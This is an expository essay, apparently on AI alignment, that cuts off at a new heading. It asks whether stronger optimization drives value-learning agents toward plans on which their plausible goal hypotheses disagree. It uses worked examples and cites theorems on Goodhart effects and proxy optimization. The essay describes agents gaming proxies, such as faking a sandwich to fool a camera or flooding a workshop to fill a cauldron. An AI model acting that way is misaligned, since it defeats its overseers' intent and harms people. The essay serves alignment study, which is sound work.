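# Why optimization pressure steers agents toward inputs where value hypotheses disagree

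## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Value learning is part of AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. A value-learning agent infers its goal from evidence about people, such as labelled examples, ratings, demonstrations or answers to questions, and then searches for a plan that scores well on what it has inferred. The evidence is finite, so several goals usually fit it, and the agent has to act without knowing which is right.

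One natural remedy is for the agent to stop and consult a person whenever the goals that fit the evidence point to different actions. This takes little of the person's time if such cases are rare, but there is an argument that they would be common for a strong agent. Optimization pressure is how widely and how hard an agent searches for high-scoring options. The argument is that the more pressure there is, the more often the agent will prefer a plan on which the remaining goals conflict. An agent capable enough to be really useful might then have to ask permission for most of what it wants to do.

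### Several goals that fit the same data

The usual illustration is a story about tanks. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues retell a version in which the US Army built a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did so well on so little data that the researchers grew suspicious. They found that it had learned to measure brightness, because all the pictures of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all the pictures of American tanks on a cloudy one.

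This story is a parable and almost certainly never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, collects contradictory versions going back to 1992. In some, the tanks were photographed in sunshine, in others under clouds, and in one the network detected the angle of the shadows. The story probably grew from a speculative question that Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, asked at a conference in the 1960s about someone else's early network.

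The point holds even though the tank story has been debunked. "Soviet tank" and "bright picture" pick out the same training photographs, so studying those photographs further can't separate the two concepts. A labeled photograph of a Soviet tank under cloud would. Taylor and colleagues want a system that notices the missing case and asks about it, and they call this problem inductive ambiguity identification. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, defines an inductive ambiguity as a situation with "more than one simple concept that fits the data", even when one is much simpler than the rest.

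Asking many questions is not enough to solve this problem, because the questions have to discriminate between different ideas of what the user meant. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* (Arbital was a website of explanatory articles, and Yudkowsky wrote much of its AI material) imagines a network that has already settled on brightness as its test for a tank and is now trying to locate the exact boundary. It shows the user random fields of pixels at medium brightness. The user, who doesn't know what the images are for, answers "not a tank" every time. The network ends up with a more exact brightness threshold, but it has used up the user's patience and is as wrong as before.

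The same problem can arise with goals. In another example from Taylor and colleagues, people train a system to put food in a room so that somebody gets lunch. They set various objects on a scale in front of a camera and label the readings from food as good and the rest as bad. The system later works out how to make an object that weighs as much as a sandwich and looks like one from where the camera and the human are. The training data don't settle whether this counts as success. They fit both "there is food in the room" and "the camera, the scale and the human all register food", because they include no case where one was true and the other false.

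Each of those two readings is a value hypothesis, a candidate account of what people want that gives every option a score. A value hypothesis is plausible if it still fits all the data the agent has seen. Disagreement is the spread of the scores that the plausible hypotheses give to one option. It is high for the fake and zero for a real sandwich, which both hypotheses give full marks.

### When disagreement is worth a question

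Plausible value hypotheses will differ at least slightly about almost everything. If every difference were grounds for a question, agents would trivially have to ask all the time, no matter how hard they searched. A disagreement should therefore count only if it could change what the agent ought to do.

That test compares a plan with a fallback, which is a safe default such as doing nothing. An option is disputed if it is better than the fallback under some plausible hypotheses and worse under others. A query is a question that the agent asks before it acts, and the overseer is the person or group who answers it.

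Suppose a household robot is choosing lunch for a guest and has two plausible hypotheses about the guest's tastes. Its fallback is to make no lunch, which scores 0 on both. Vegetable soup scores 9 on one hypothesis and 3 on the other. The disagreement of 6 is large, but soup scores above the fallback on both hypotheses, so the robot can cook it. Peanut noodles score 1 if the guest likes peanuts and −1 if the guest dislikes them. The disagreement is only 2, but the noodles are disputed because they score above the fallback on one hypothesis and below it on the other, so the robot should ask before serving them.

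The test only protects the guest from ending up worse off than with no lunch. If the robot could also make a salad that scores 5 on both hypotheses, the hypotheses would disagree about whether soup or salad is better, and a robot that cooks the soup without asking may give up 2 points. Designers who find that loss unacceptable could have the agent ask whenever the ranking of its best plans is in doubt, but it would then ask many more questions. The definition of a disputed option is also much less useful without a safe default. "Do nothing" is a reasonable default for a cook but a poor one for an anaesthetist halfway through an operation.

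### The argument in four steps

With these terms the informal argument is short.

1. The agent's data cover ordinary cases.
2. The data hold the plausible hypotheses together on those ordinary cases, and nothing holds them together elsewhere.
3. Strong optimization pressure carries the search out of the ordinary region, because the highest-scoring plans lie beyond it.
4. So the agent's favourite plan tends to be a disputed one.

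A number puzzle in Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates the mechanism. Someone has a category in mind and says yes to 3, 5, 13 and 19 and no to 4, 14 and 28. These answers fit "all odd numbers", "odd numbers between 3 and 19" and "primes between 3 and 19". The puzzle becomes a search if an agent can either name a number or stay silent. Naming a number in the category scores that number of points, naming one outside it scores −1, and staying silent scores 0. The agent gives each of the three rules a probability of one third and picks the number with the highest expected score.

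If the agent can only look at numbers up to 20, it picks 19, and all three rules approve. If it can look up to 50, it still picks 19, because 49 is worth only (49 − 1 − 1)/3, or about 16. Let it look up to 1,000 and it picks 999, which is worth about 332 in expectation and which two of the three rules reject. The evidence is the same, and so are the rules and the agent's confidence in them. Only the reach of the search has grown, and the favourite has gone from undisputed to disputed. (The rules also part company over 9, which is odd and not prime. That disagreement sits well inside the range of the data and never matters, because an agent in search of large numbers has no interest in 9.)

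How much of this carries over to real agents depends on the steps, and they are not equally secure.

It is fairly safe to assume that the data cover ordinary cases, because people can only label situations they can produce or think to describe. The assumption is less safe for an agent that chooses its own training questions. Taylor and colleagues describe learners that select, or even synthesize, the picture that would rule out one of their remaining hypotheses, such as an American tank in sunshine. An agent like that can deliberately extend the range of its data.

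The plausible hypotheses all fit the training cases by definition, since the agent drops any that don't. The claim that nothing else makes them agree is an assumption, and it can be false. If every hypothesis the agent considers is a straight line, two exact measurements at different inputs determine the value at every other input, however remote. Hypotheses disagree outside the data only if the agent considers a wide enough variety of them. Human values seem likely to require such variety, but that is a judgement about human values rather than a mathematical result.

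The step about search assumes that better-scoring plans exist outside the familiar region and that the agent can find them. In a 2016 talk, which she published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Jessica Taylor expected edge cases to become more common and more hazardous once systems search wider spaces of solutions than humans are likely, or even able, to consider. She had no measurements to support this forecast.

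The tank story is slightly misleading here, because a classifier takes whatever pictures it is given, while an agent picks its own inputs. Taylor and colleagues come close to this point when they ask what happens if the Soviets respond to the network by disguising their tanks as American ones. The usual statistical guarantees assume that future cases resemble past ones, so they no longer hold when the cases depend on the system's own behaviour. With a planning agent, this can happen without an enemy, because the agent searches for inputs that score well, and the unusual ones do.

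The fourth step, the conclusion, does not follow from the first three alone. Hypotheses may disagree widely outside the data and still all rank a plan above the fallback, as they did with the soup. Whether the agent favours a disputed plan also depends on how it combines the scores. If a wrong number in the number game lost as many points as a right one would have earned, the expected score for choosing 999 would drop to −333, and the agent would stay with 19 however far it could see. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a related suggestion in the comments on Yudkowsky's page, where the running example is a machine that has to make a burrito after seeing a few. He wrote that the machine should make the thing that is most likely to be a burrito, rather than the most burrito-like thing it can make. An agent built on that principle has a reason to avoid disputed options. The fourth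 step therefore needs a further premise about the agent's decision rule and the sizes of possible gains and losses. The usual grounds for thinking that this premise often holds are the optimizer's curse (the option with the highest estimate tends to be one whose estimate is too high) and Goodhart effects (a measure loses its link to the thing measured once someone optimizes it).

### Edge instantiation

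Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, which Yudkowsky last edited on 12 March 2016, describes how strong search leads to extreme and unintended cases, because these tend to score highest on a goal. Its worked example is the sorcerer's apprentice.

Suppose you tell an agent to fill a cauldron, meaning with about four buckets of water. The goal you gave it rises with the amount of water touching the inside of the cauldron, so 4,000 buckets score higher than four, and the agent floods the workplace. You add a rule that the agent may not move more than 50 kilograms of material. It uses the 50 kilograms to build helpers, which build more helpers, and the workplace floods again. Next you try to remove the incentive for excess by scoring 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise. Four buckets now give the agent only a 99.9 per cent chance of a full score, since a helper might break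 down or somebody might take water out. A swarm of helpers refilling the cauldron forever raises that chance to 99.99 per cent, so the agent floods the workplace a third time.

Arbital stresses that the agent's drift to the extreme is systematic. An agent that picked at random among all the ways to fill a cauldron might surprise you only now and then. Arbital borrows its explanation from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In the passage that Taylor and colleagues quote, Russell describes a system that optimizes a function of *n* variables when its objective depends on only *k* of them. Such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If the objective leaves out the state of the floor, the agent will accept any amount of damage to the floor to gain the last hundredth of a per cent of certainty that the cauldron is full.

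Russell's remark also explains why hypotheses that agree on typical cases should disagree on extreme ones. Suppose the agent learned its task by watching people fill cauldrons, and the floor stayed dry in every demonstration. The hypotheses "they want a full cauldron" and "they want a full cauldron and a dry floor" both fit, because a hypothesis can leave out a variable that never changed and still match the data. If the agent searches for plans using the first hypothesis, it will let the floor get as wet as helps fill the cauldron, and it will arrive at a plan that scores terribly under the second.

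Edge instantiation is evidence that strong search goes wrong at the edge, but it is weaker evidence that the agent's own hypotheses will reveal the problem by disagreeing. Yudkowsky's apprentice has one fixed goal. For an agent that keeps both hypotheses in mind, the flood counts as a loss on one of them, so the agent will flood the workplace only if the gain on the other is larger. The variables that remain free for such an agent are the ones that none of its hypotheses include. It may well push those to extremes without producing any disagreement.

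Arbital names two premises that the claim rests on. The first is the orthogonality thesis, the view that a capable agent can have almost any goal, so intelligence alone does not lead it to pursue what its makers intended. The second is that human values are complex. If they were simple, someone could write them down in full, and the most extreme plan would also be the best one. People who reject either premise have little reason to fear extreme plans.

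### What the 2016 proposals ask for

Yudkowsky's pages on ambiguous inductions and edge instantiation already connect the two ideas. In the first, he hopes that a good method for spotting ambiguous inductions "would help catch edge instantiations". In the second, he considers powerful agents that only ever invent unremarkable solutions. Ambiguity would still be a severe problem for these agents, he writes, but they would at least lack "a systematic drive toward extremes" that exploits it. This is an early form of the claim about optimization pressure. Neither page contains a calculation of how often a strong agent would encounter disputed options.

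Taylor, Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch turned the first of these ideas into a research problem called inductive ambiguity identification, which they list first among eight topics. The goal is a system that detects ambiguity automatically while "querying the user only when necessary". They want a guarantee that after a certain period the system makes no significant mistakes. They also want methods that still work for systems far more capable than those of their day, because otherwise a wide gap will open between what people can do safely with such systems and what they can do efficiently.

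These demands are hard to meet together. An agent that asks about everything makes no mistakes of its own but is useless. Taylor said in her talk that she hoped for a system that would use a moderate amount of human help while doing most of the intellectual work itself. The overseer's attention is limited, and it is also hard to decide what to ask about first and to avoid manipulating the person who answers, as Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* mentions. The agenda's leading candidate is a family of learners that answer only when their plausible hypotheses agree. For simple sets of hypotheses, these learners provably make a limited number of queries, assuming that one of the agent's hypotheses is correct (an assumption called realizability).

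Christiano doubted that ambiguity was the real difficulty. In a comment on the Arbital page about ambiguous inductions, he wrote that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could work out what was going on, for instance by predicting what a human would say about two rival classifications of a new image. He thought the remaining problem was making the system care about people's preferences, including their preferences about when it should ask. A stronger agent searches further from its data, but if he is right, it is also better at guessing the overseer's answer, and an agent that can guess reliably has no need to ask. A reply on the same page objected that this is circular, because a system that has to learn by induction what a "user" is and what the user "wants" cannot assume it has already resolved the ambiguities in those concepts. Predicting what the overseer would say about a bizarre plan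 also requires extrapolating from ordinary cases.

The two sides could both be right about different stages of an agent's operation. Each answer to a query provides data that eliminates hypotheses, so an agent may ask many questions early on and few later. Whether queries become rare depends on whether the answers extend the region where the plausible hypotheses agree faster than the agent's search moves outward, which it keeps doing as the agent gains new abilities and options.

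So the question is whether a strong agent can keep its queries rare and, if it can, whether they are rare for a good reason. The reason would be good if earlier answers had made the hypotheses converge on the truth in the situations where the agent acts, or if the agent could find excellent plans that every plausible hypothesis endorses. But the agent would ask just as few questions if all its hypotheses shared the same mistake, or if it had considered too few hypotheses for any to disagree. An overseer who only counts the questions could not tell the good reasons from the bad ones.

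## Calculations: when choosing the best plan also chooses disagreement

Whether a harder search makes the favourite plan more disputed depends on the plan's lead and the disagreement about it. The lead is the plan's average score across the plausible hypotheses minus the fallback's score. The calculations below measure disagreement by the standard deviation of the plan's scores. If those scores follow a bell curve (a normal distribution), the lead divided by the disagreement determines the share of hypotheses under which the plan scores below the fallback. That share is half at a ratio of 0, about 16 per cent at 1, about 2 per cent at 2 and about 0.1 per cent at 3. The size of the share matters, rather than whether it is zero, because a bell curve has no end and the share is therefore never zero.

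Search can therefore raise the disagreement about the favourite without making it more disputed, as long as the lead grows just as fast.

Several mechanisms could push the hypotheses apart, and they resemble known ways for a measure to fail. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, list four. In regressional Goodhart, picking the highest measurement also picks a lucky measurement error. In extremal Goodhart, selection moves into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, somebody acts on the system and the action itself breaks the link. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with other goals exploits the measure. (Nobody works against the agent in the models below, so the adversarial kind drops out.)

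### Noisy estimates

Suppose an analyst has to choose among three investments that are all worth 0. Each of her estimates has a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. She picks the investment with the highest estimate, which is 0.85 on average, so she should expect to be disappointed by that amount even though no single estimate is biased. With thirty such investments, the expected disappointment is about 2. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect.

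Real differences between the options weaken the curse, though less than the original article claimed. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the wrong numbers to an error in their simulation. When the true values of the three options lie 1 apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally reported. It falls to 0.07 when they lie 3 apart, where the analyst picks the right option 98 per cent of the time. So the curse mostly affects choices between nearly tied options, and an agent that searches thousands of plans will find many near ties.

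*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the general case and applies it to language-model systems that try out changes to themselves and keep the one that scores best. With fresh measurements, the winner's score overstates its true value by (1 − h²) × σ × κ, where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the fraction of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of as many draws from a standard bell curve as there are candidates (0.85 for three). If the measurements have no noise, h² is 1 and the winner's score isn't overstated.

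The curse can also affect a single candidate if the agent accepts it only when it seems better than the fallback. If a change does harm of size *e*, and the error in measuring its value has a standard deviation of *e*, the measurement favours the change about one time in six. In those cases it overstates the change's value by 1.53*e* on average.

Nothing so far makes the agent prefer plans it understands poorly. That can happen only if some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose again that every plan is worth 0, the same as the fallback. Estimates for ordinary plans come from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. Each plan has a 1 per cent chance of being unusual, and estimates for unusual plans have standard deviation 3 because the data contain less information about them. The agent takes the plan with the highest estimate.

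| Plans searched | Chance that an unusual plan wins |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 75% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% |

The results in the table come from the tails of the two score distributions. An unusual plan scores above 4 about 9 per cent of the time, while an ordinary plan does so about once in 30,000. When the search covers so many plans that the winner has to score above 4, nearly all the plans that could win are unusual.

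Making the unusual plans rarer only postpones this. The largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution grows roughly like √(2 ln N), a classical result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to analyse selection among a language model's answers. By this estimate, if 1 per cent of plans are unusual, the best unusual plan overtakes the best ordinary one after about 180 plans. If one in a million is unusual, this happens after about 6 million plans, when the agent has come across only about six unusual ones.

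A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gave an example with boxes of coins. One box held 50 coins and was labeled correctly. Nine others held 45 coins each, but the commenter had shifted their labels by the difference between two 20-sided dice, and the highest label was 60. A chooser who trusted the labels would have taken that box and ended up with five fewer coins than the best box held.

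*Whether or Where?* (2026) studies best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and a reward model (a model trained on human judgments to score another model's behaviour) picks the one it scores highest. Suppose the reward model's errors are normally distributed, with a spread that depends on the answer's true quality. The paper proves that as N grows, the quality of the chosen answer converges on the level where the spread is largest. This can be worse than picking an answer at random. If the spread is proportional to the true score's distance from zero, and the worst answers lie further from zero than the best ones, the chosen answer's quality converges on the worst level.

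This is regressional Goodhart with unequal noise. It steers the agent towards plans that the hypotheses disagree about, if they disagree most about the plans that the data constrain least. But in a search over 10,000 plans, the winner's lead over the fallback is typically about 2.5 times the disagreement about it, so only about 1 per cent of the hypotheses put it below the fallback. On average, half of them put a randomly picked plan below the fallback. The agent would therefore go ahead with some confidence, even though the winning plan is worth no more than doing nothing.

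Smith and Winkler propose that the analyst combine her estimates with a prior, meaning what she believed about such options before the analysis. If the true values of plans have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an ordinary plan whose estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1 should have its score multiplied by a half. An unusual plan whose error has a standard deviation of 3 should have its score multiplied by a tenth. A score of 8 on the unusual plan then shrinks to 0.8, while a score of 4 on the ordinary plan shrinks only to 2. The adjustment therefore favours the ordinary plan, reversing the pull towards poorly understood plans.

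An agent that weights its hypotheses correctly by Bayes' rule has already made this correction, because its average score is the corrected estimate. A reward model fitted to ratings may not have made it. The correction also requires a sensible prior and accurate estimates of the error sizes, and several of the essay's readers doubted that anyone would have them.

Even a perfect Bayesian can be drawn toward unusual plans. Suppose the true values of unusual plans have a standard deviation of 3, as do the errors in their estimates, while for ordinary plans both standard deviations are 1. Correcting for error halves every estimate, so the corrected scores of unusual plans still vary three times as much as those of ordinary plans, and the table above applies unchanged. The agent is now right to favour unusual plans, because the best of them are excellent, but its value hypotheses also disagree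 about them three times as much as about ordinary plans.

### Extrapolation

Now suppose that plans differ in only one respect, *x*, and that each hypothesis is a straight line relating *x* to value, rather than a separate score for each plan. The agent considers every such line. People rate 100 plans, half with *x* = −1 and half with *x* = 1, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. From these ratings, the agent learns the line's height at *x* = 0 and its slope, each to within about 0.1.

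At a distance *d* from the centre, the disagreement between the plausible lines is 0.1 × √(1 + d²). It is 0.14 at the edge of the data, 1 at a distance of 10, and 10 at a distance of 100. Past the edge, it is nearly proportional to distance. Even a little noise in the ratings is enough to cause this disagreement, whereas exact measurements would have left none.

Linear hypotheses also push the agent toward extreme plans. A straight line with nonzero slope has its highest point at one end of the range the agent can reach. If the agent can reach ten times as far, it will go ten times as far, and the disagreement about its favourite plan will be ten times as large.

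The lead grows with distance as well. Let the fallback be *x* = 0, with a value of 0 by definition, and let the agent's estimate of the slope be 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A plan at distance *x* then has a lead of *x* and a disagreement of 0.5*x*. The ratio of lead to disagreement is 2 at every distance, so the plan is worse than the fallback under the same 2.3 per cent of hypotheses at a distance of 1 as at 1,000.

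The amount at stake grows with distance. The value of asking is how much more the agent expects to gain by choosing after it hears the answer than by choosing now. For a perfect answer about a plan with a positive lead μ and disagreement σ, this is σφ(μ/σ) − μΦ(−μ/σ), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the share of the curve's area to the left of that point. On the sloping line, the formula gives about 0.0042 for each unit of distance. If a query is as bad for the overseer as losing 0.1 in value, the agent should act without asking up to a distance of about 24 and ask beyond it. So a stronger agent has more reason to ask even when the odds that it is wrong are unchanged.

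The odds do change with distance if the hypotheses can be curved. Suppose the agent is certain that the slope is 1 but allows for a small curvature, so that the value is *x* + *c*x², where *c* has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01. At a distance of 1, the curvature shifts the score by about 0.01, too little to notice in noisy ratings. At 10, the plan still has positive value under practically every hypothesis. At 100, its value is negative under about 16 per cent of them, and at 1,000 under about 46 per cent. Proponents of the informal argument have this kind of case in mind, where the disagreement grows with the square of the distance while the lead grows only in proportion to it.

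The corresponding failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's list is extremal Goodhart, which they split into two cases. In "model insufficiency", the learner's model of the relationship is too simple, for example because it drops higher-order terms of a polynomial that were small where the data lay. In "change in regime", the relationship itself changes at the extremes, as when a wind gauge reads low above the speed it was designed for. A flexible set of hypotheses would disagree in the first case but may not in the second, because the ordinary readings contain no evidence that the gauge will fail.

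An agent that commits to one line gets no warning in either case. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives the example of a treatment that can take any level from 0 to 1. Someone fits a straight line to the data, and it predicts well on held-out cases. Because the line slopes upwards, the optimizer chooses level 1, where there is little data and the true outcome is zero, so none of the promised gain is real. The test didn't reveal this because its cases came from the old mix of treatments, and the optimizer's choice changed that mix.

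### A neglected variable

The clearest source of disputed plans is a variable that never changed in the data. Russell's remark about extreme values concerned variables that the objective leaves out. For an agent with many hypotheses, the counterpart is a variable whose effects on value cancel out across those hypotheses.

Suppose an agent runs a greenhouse and discovers an additive nobody has used before. A dose of *B* raises the harvest by ln(1 + B), so returns diminish. The agent knows fairly well how much people value a larger harvest, and gives each unit a weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. The additive also changes the fruit's flavour in proportion to the dose. Every tomato in the data tasted the same, so the agent has no idea whether people will like the change, and gives each unit of it a weight with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

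The flavour contributes nothing on average, so the average score is ln(1 + B). This score always rises with B, so an agent that maximizes it will use the largest dose it can get. The fallback is to use none.

| Largest dose available | Lead | Disagreement | Chance of doing worse than the fallback | Value of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.0 | 24% | 0.15 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 10 | 41% | 2.9 |
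| 100 | 4.6 | 100 | 48% | 38 |

The favourite plan's lead grows logarithmically with the dose, while the disagreement grows in proportion to it, so the chance that the plan is the right choice approaches 50%. The value of asking changes even more. At a dose of 1, acting without asking is worth 0.69 on average, and a perfect answer would add about a fifth to that. At a dose of 100, the answer would add eight times the value of acting without asking.

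But the agent needs to ask about the flavour only once. If the overseer tells it exactly how much people like the flavour, the disagreement about a dose of 100 drops from 100 to about 0.46, which is due to uncertainty about the harvest. The same answer applies to every other plan that uses the flavour, whatever the dose. More optimization pressure makes that query more valuable but doesn't make a second one necessary.

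A bare yes or no gives the agent less information. If the overseer approves the dose of 100, the agent can infer that smaller doses are fine too, because they gain more harvest per unit of flavour. If the overseer refuses, there is still about a 16 per cent chance that a dose of 10 would have been acceptable, and about a 49 per cent chance for a dose of 1, so the agent has reason to ask about smaller doses.

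The example depends heavily on the average weight being zero. Suppose the agent starts with a mild suspicion that people dislike odd flavours, so the weight averages −0.5. The best dose is then 1, however much additive the agent could obtain. About 42 per cent of the hypotheses still reject that plan, but a wider search no longer makes it worse. If the weight averages −1, the agent leaves the additive alone. An agent that expects most side effects to be bad would seldom run into this problem, but it would also reject some tomatoes that people would like.

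This comes closest to what Manheim and Garrabrant call causal Goodhart, where an agent raises the measure by finding and changing a cause that was constant in the situation its overseers had in mind. The greenhouse agent does this without any conflict of aims.

#### The theorem about incomplete goals

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns Russell's remark into a theorem. In its model, the world has several attributes, and people always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. A robot receives a proxy, a goal that includes only some of the attributes, and improves the world by that standard for as long as it can.

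If the robot settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower an unmentioned attribute a little and use the freed resources to increase a mentioned one. That would raise the proxy score, so the state wouldn't be final.

That need not be a disaster, but the main theorem gives two conditions under which it is. The first is, loosely, that moving the world too far in any direction is either impossible or bad. (The exact requirement is that, for every utility level, the set of states that satisfy the resource limit and have at least that utility is compact, which for sets like these means closed and bounded.) The second is that at least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall low enough. When both conditions hold, optimizing the proxy eventually pushes people's utility below any given level. Diminishing returns in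 every attribute are the natural way to meet the first condition. In the paper's example, the designers of a recommender system care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Whichever two of these they put into the proxy, total utility rises at first and later falls.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth objects that the theorem is both too weak and too strong. His example has two goods, happiness *x* and beauty *y*, whose sum is what matters, with the limits 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and neither good below 0. Optimizing a proxy that includes only happiness drives the world to about (4.25, 0). This lowers the total if the world starts at (3, 3), but raises it slightly if it starts at (2, 2), because beauty can't fall below 0. If beauty could fall to −10, the total would end up near −5.7. The theorem doesn't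 establish whether real lower bounds are low enough. Its assumptions also rule out any utility function with a floor, though proxies can plainly do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things get.

Neth proposes a replacement condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some feature the proxy omits is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Fully optimizing the proxy then leaves people worse off than they are today. If the fallback is to leave things as they are, the plan that optimizes the proxy is disputed, because it scores well on a hypothesis that omits the feature and below the fallback on one that includes it.

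Both results concern a fixed proxy with no uncertainty, so neither shows that an agent with both hypotheses would choose such a plan. An agent that averages over its hypotheses in effect has a goal that includes every attribute in any of them, so the theorem no longer applies directly. It applies again only when the average weight on an attribute is close to zero, as with the flavour of the tomatoes, or when no hypothesis includes the attribute. In the second case, the hypotheses agree on the ruinous plan, so no disagreement prompts a query.

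Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also studied what happens if people can revise the proxy. They assume that the robot lowers unmentioned attributes only to raise mentioned ones. People can then keep improving their outcomes by always naming the attributes they currently care about most, relative to the resources needed to raise them. This works until those attributes matter no more, by that measure, than the next most important one, and only if the robot doesn't change the world too much between revisions. In the greenhouse, one answer was enough because the weight on flavour never changed. Here the weights shift as some things become plentiful and others scarce, and a faster robot needs more frequent guidance. Neth points out that the scheme requires people to measure the same attributes whose obscurity led them to use a proxy.

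### Where search does not favour disagreement

Models in which the claim is false are just as easy to build. Suppose four hypotheses score every plan independently, with every score drawn from the same normal distribution centered on the fallback's score of 0. The agent picks the plan with the highest mean score. For normal scores, the mean of the four and the spread among them are statistically independent, so the hypotheses disagree no more, on average, about the best of 10,000 plans than about a random one.

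In this model, the best plan becomes less disputed as the agent searches more plans, because its average value rises. A stronger agent would therefore ask less. The four hypotheses disagree about whether a plan is better than the fallback 88 per cent of the time when the plan is chosen at random, about 30 per cent when it is the best of 100, and about 6 per cent when it is the best of 10,000.

This independence is specific to the bell curve. If each hypothesis also gives a score of 100 to one plan in a thousand, the winner among 1,000 plans will almost always be one that a single hypothesis scores at 100 and the other three give ordinary scores. Its average score is about 25, and about two-thirds of the time, at least one of the other three scores it below the fallback.

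Extrapolation doesn't attract the agent if its estimates return to an average far from the tested plans. Many Bayesian models behave this way, because they predict a plan's score from its similarity to plans already tested and fall back on the prior average when nothing similar has been tested. Suppose a tested plan scores 1, the prior average is 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between two plans at distance *d* is e^(−d²/2). The estimate is 1 at the tested plan, 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.14 at a distance of 2, while the disagreement rises from 0 to 0.80 and then 0.99. The plausible hypotheses disagree widely about remote plans, but an agent that maximizes the average score across them still chooses the tested plan, however far it can search.

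The agent stays near the tested plan only if that plan scored better than average. If it had scored −1, the remote plans, with their estimate of 0, would look better, and the agent would choose one from the region where the hypotheses disagree most. So an agent with this kind of model is safest when its examples are good, and most inclined to choose plans far from them when they are poor.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, raised a more general objection in *Constructing Goodhart*. He found it surprisingly hard to construct a model in which optimizing something close to what you want turns out worse than not optimizing at all. The simplest attempt uses a proxy equal to the true value plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, and he quotes John Maxwell's answer that "you're still best off maximizing the heck out of that proxy". The highest proxy scores tend to go to plans that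 have both high true value and noise that raises the score. If true value and noise vary equally, the plan with the highest proxy score out of 10,000 has a true value about 2.7 standard deviations above average, compared with about 3.9 for the plan that is actually best.

The same is true when several hypotheses each equal the truth plus their own error. A plan with a high average score will usually have a high true value, which raises all its scores above the fallback.

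Whether this objection holds depends partly on the tails of the error, meaning how common very large errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that selecting for ever higher proxy scores brings unlimited true value if true value has no ceiling and the error is independent of it and has sufficiently thin tails. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak Goodhart effect for normally distributed errors, but with power-law errors, where very large errors are far more common, the measure can become negatively correlated with the goal.

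Thin-tailed errors are no protection once the error depends on the true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs cases in which large errors occur mainly where the true value is low, and in those cases maximizing the proxy minimizes the goal. This dependence seems realistic for a planner, because a plan that fools every camera in the building will probably have both a large error and a low true value.

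Wentworth argued that a Goodhart effect needs trade-offs. His example is the old story of Soviet nail factories that had to meet a target for the number of nails and made masses of tiny, useless ones. A factory that starts with a randomly chosen mould may well be making absurdly large nails, in which case shrinking the mould improves both their number and their usefulness. But real factories have already made the improvements that require no trade-off. They are at or near a Pareto optimum, where any gain on one measure means a loss on another, so increasing the number of nails must harm something else.

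A reader of the essay reduced this to a disc, in which the fallback determines whether the hypotheses disagree about the plan. People care about *x* + *y*, and the feasible points lie within √2 of the centre. One hypothesis values only *x*, and another values *x* + *y*. The plan that maximizes *x* is the point (1.41, 0), which scores 1.41 on both hypotheses. If the fallback is the centre, which scores 0 on both, the plan is better on both. If the fallback is (1, 1), the plan is still better on the first hypothesis, by 1.41 to 1, but worse on the second, by 1.41 to 2, because it gives up value that the fallback already provides.

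### The conditions the claim needs

For an agent that maximizes its average score, the claim that a harder search produces more disputed plans holds under these conditions:

1. The search can reach plans that the data barely constrain, and the agent's hypotheses are varied enough to differ there.
2. The agent's average score makes some of those plans attractive. A trend that continues outward will do this, and so will uncorrected noise or real variety among unusual plans. An estimate that fades to a mediocre average will not.
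3. The disagreement about the favourite grows faster than its lead over the fallback. In the noise model the ratio of lead to disagreement ends up around 2.5 after 10,000 plans. On the straight line it stays at 2, and for the greenhouse it falls from 0.69 to 0.05. Only a falling ratio makes the favourite more disputed. Trade-offs against a good fallback are the most natural source of one, since the gains then have diminishing returns while the possible losses keep growing.

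These conditions concern a single choice. For the agent to need the overseer's help most of the time, each answer must also leave some disagreement about later choices. If every plan has its own independent error, an answer about one plan gives no information about the others, so the agent can keep asking as long as it keeps finding new plans. But if the disagreement comes from one unknown slope or weight, a single good answer resolves it for every plan. Human values are presumably between these two cases, with a large but limited number of unknown weights, some of which change as the world does.

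## Theorems on how many questions an agent must ask

Learning theorists have worked out how many answers an agent needs before it can stop asking questions, for many sets of hypotheses. An agent can sometimes stop permanently after a few answers, but in other cases it has to ask about every new plan it considers. The number depends mostly on the hypotheses and on who chooses the questions.

### Learners that may not guess

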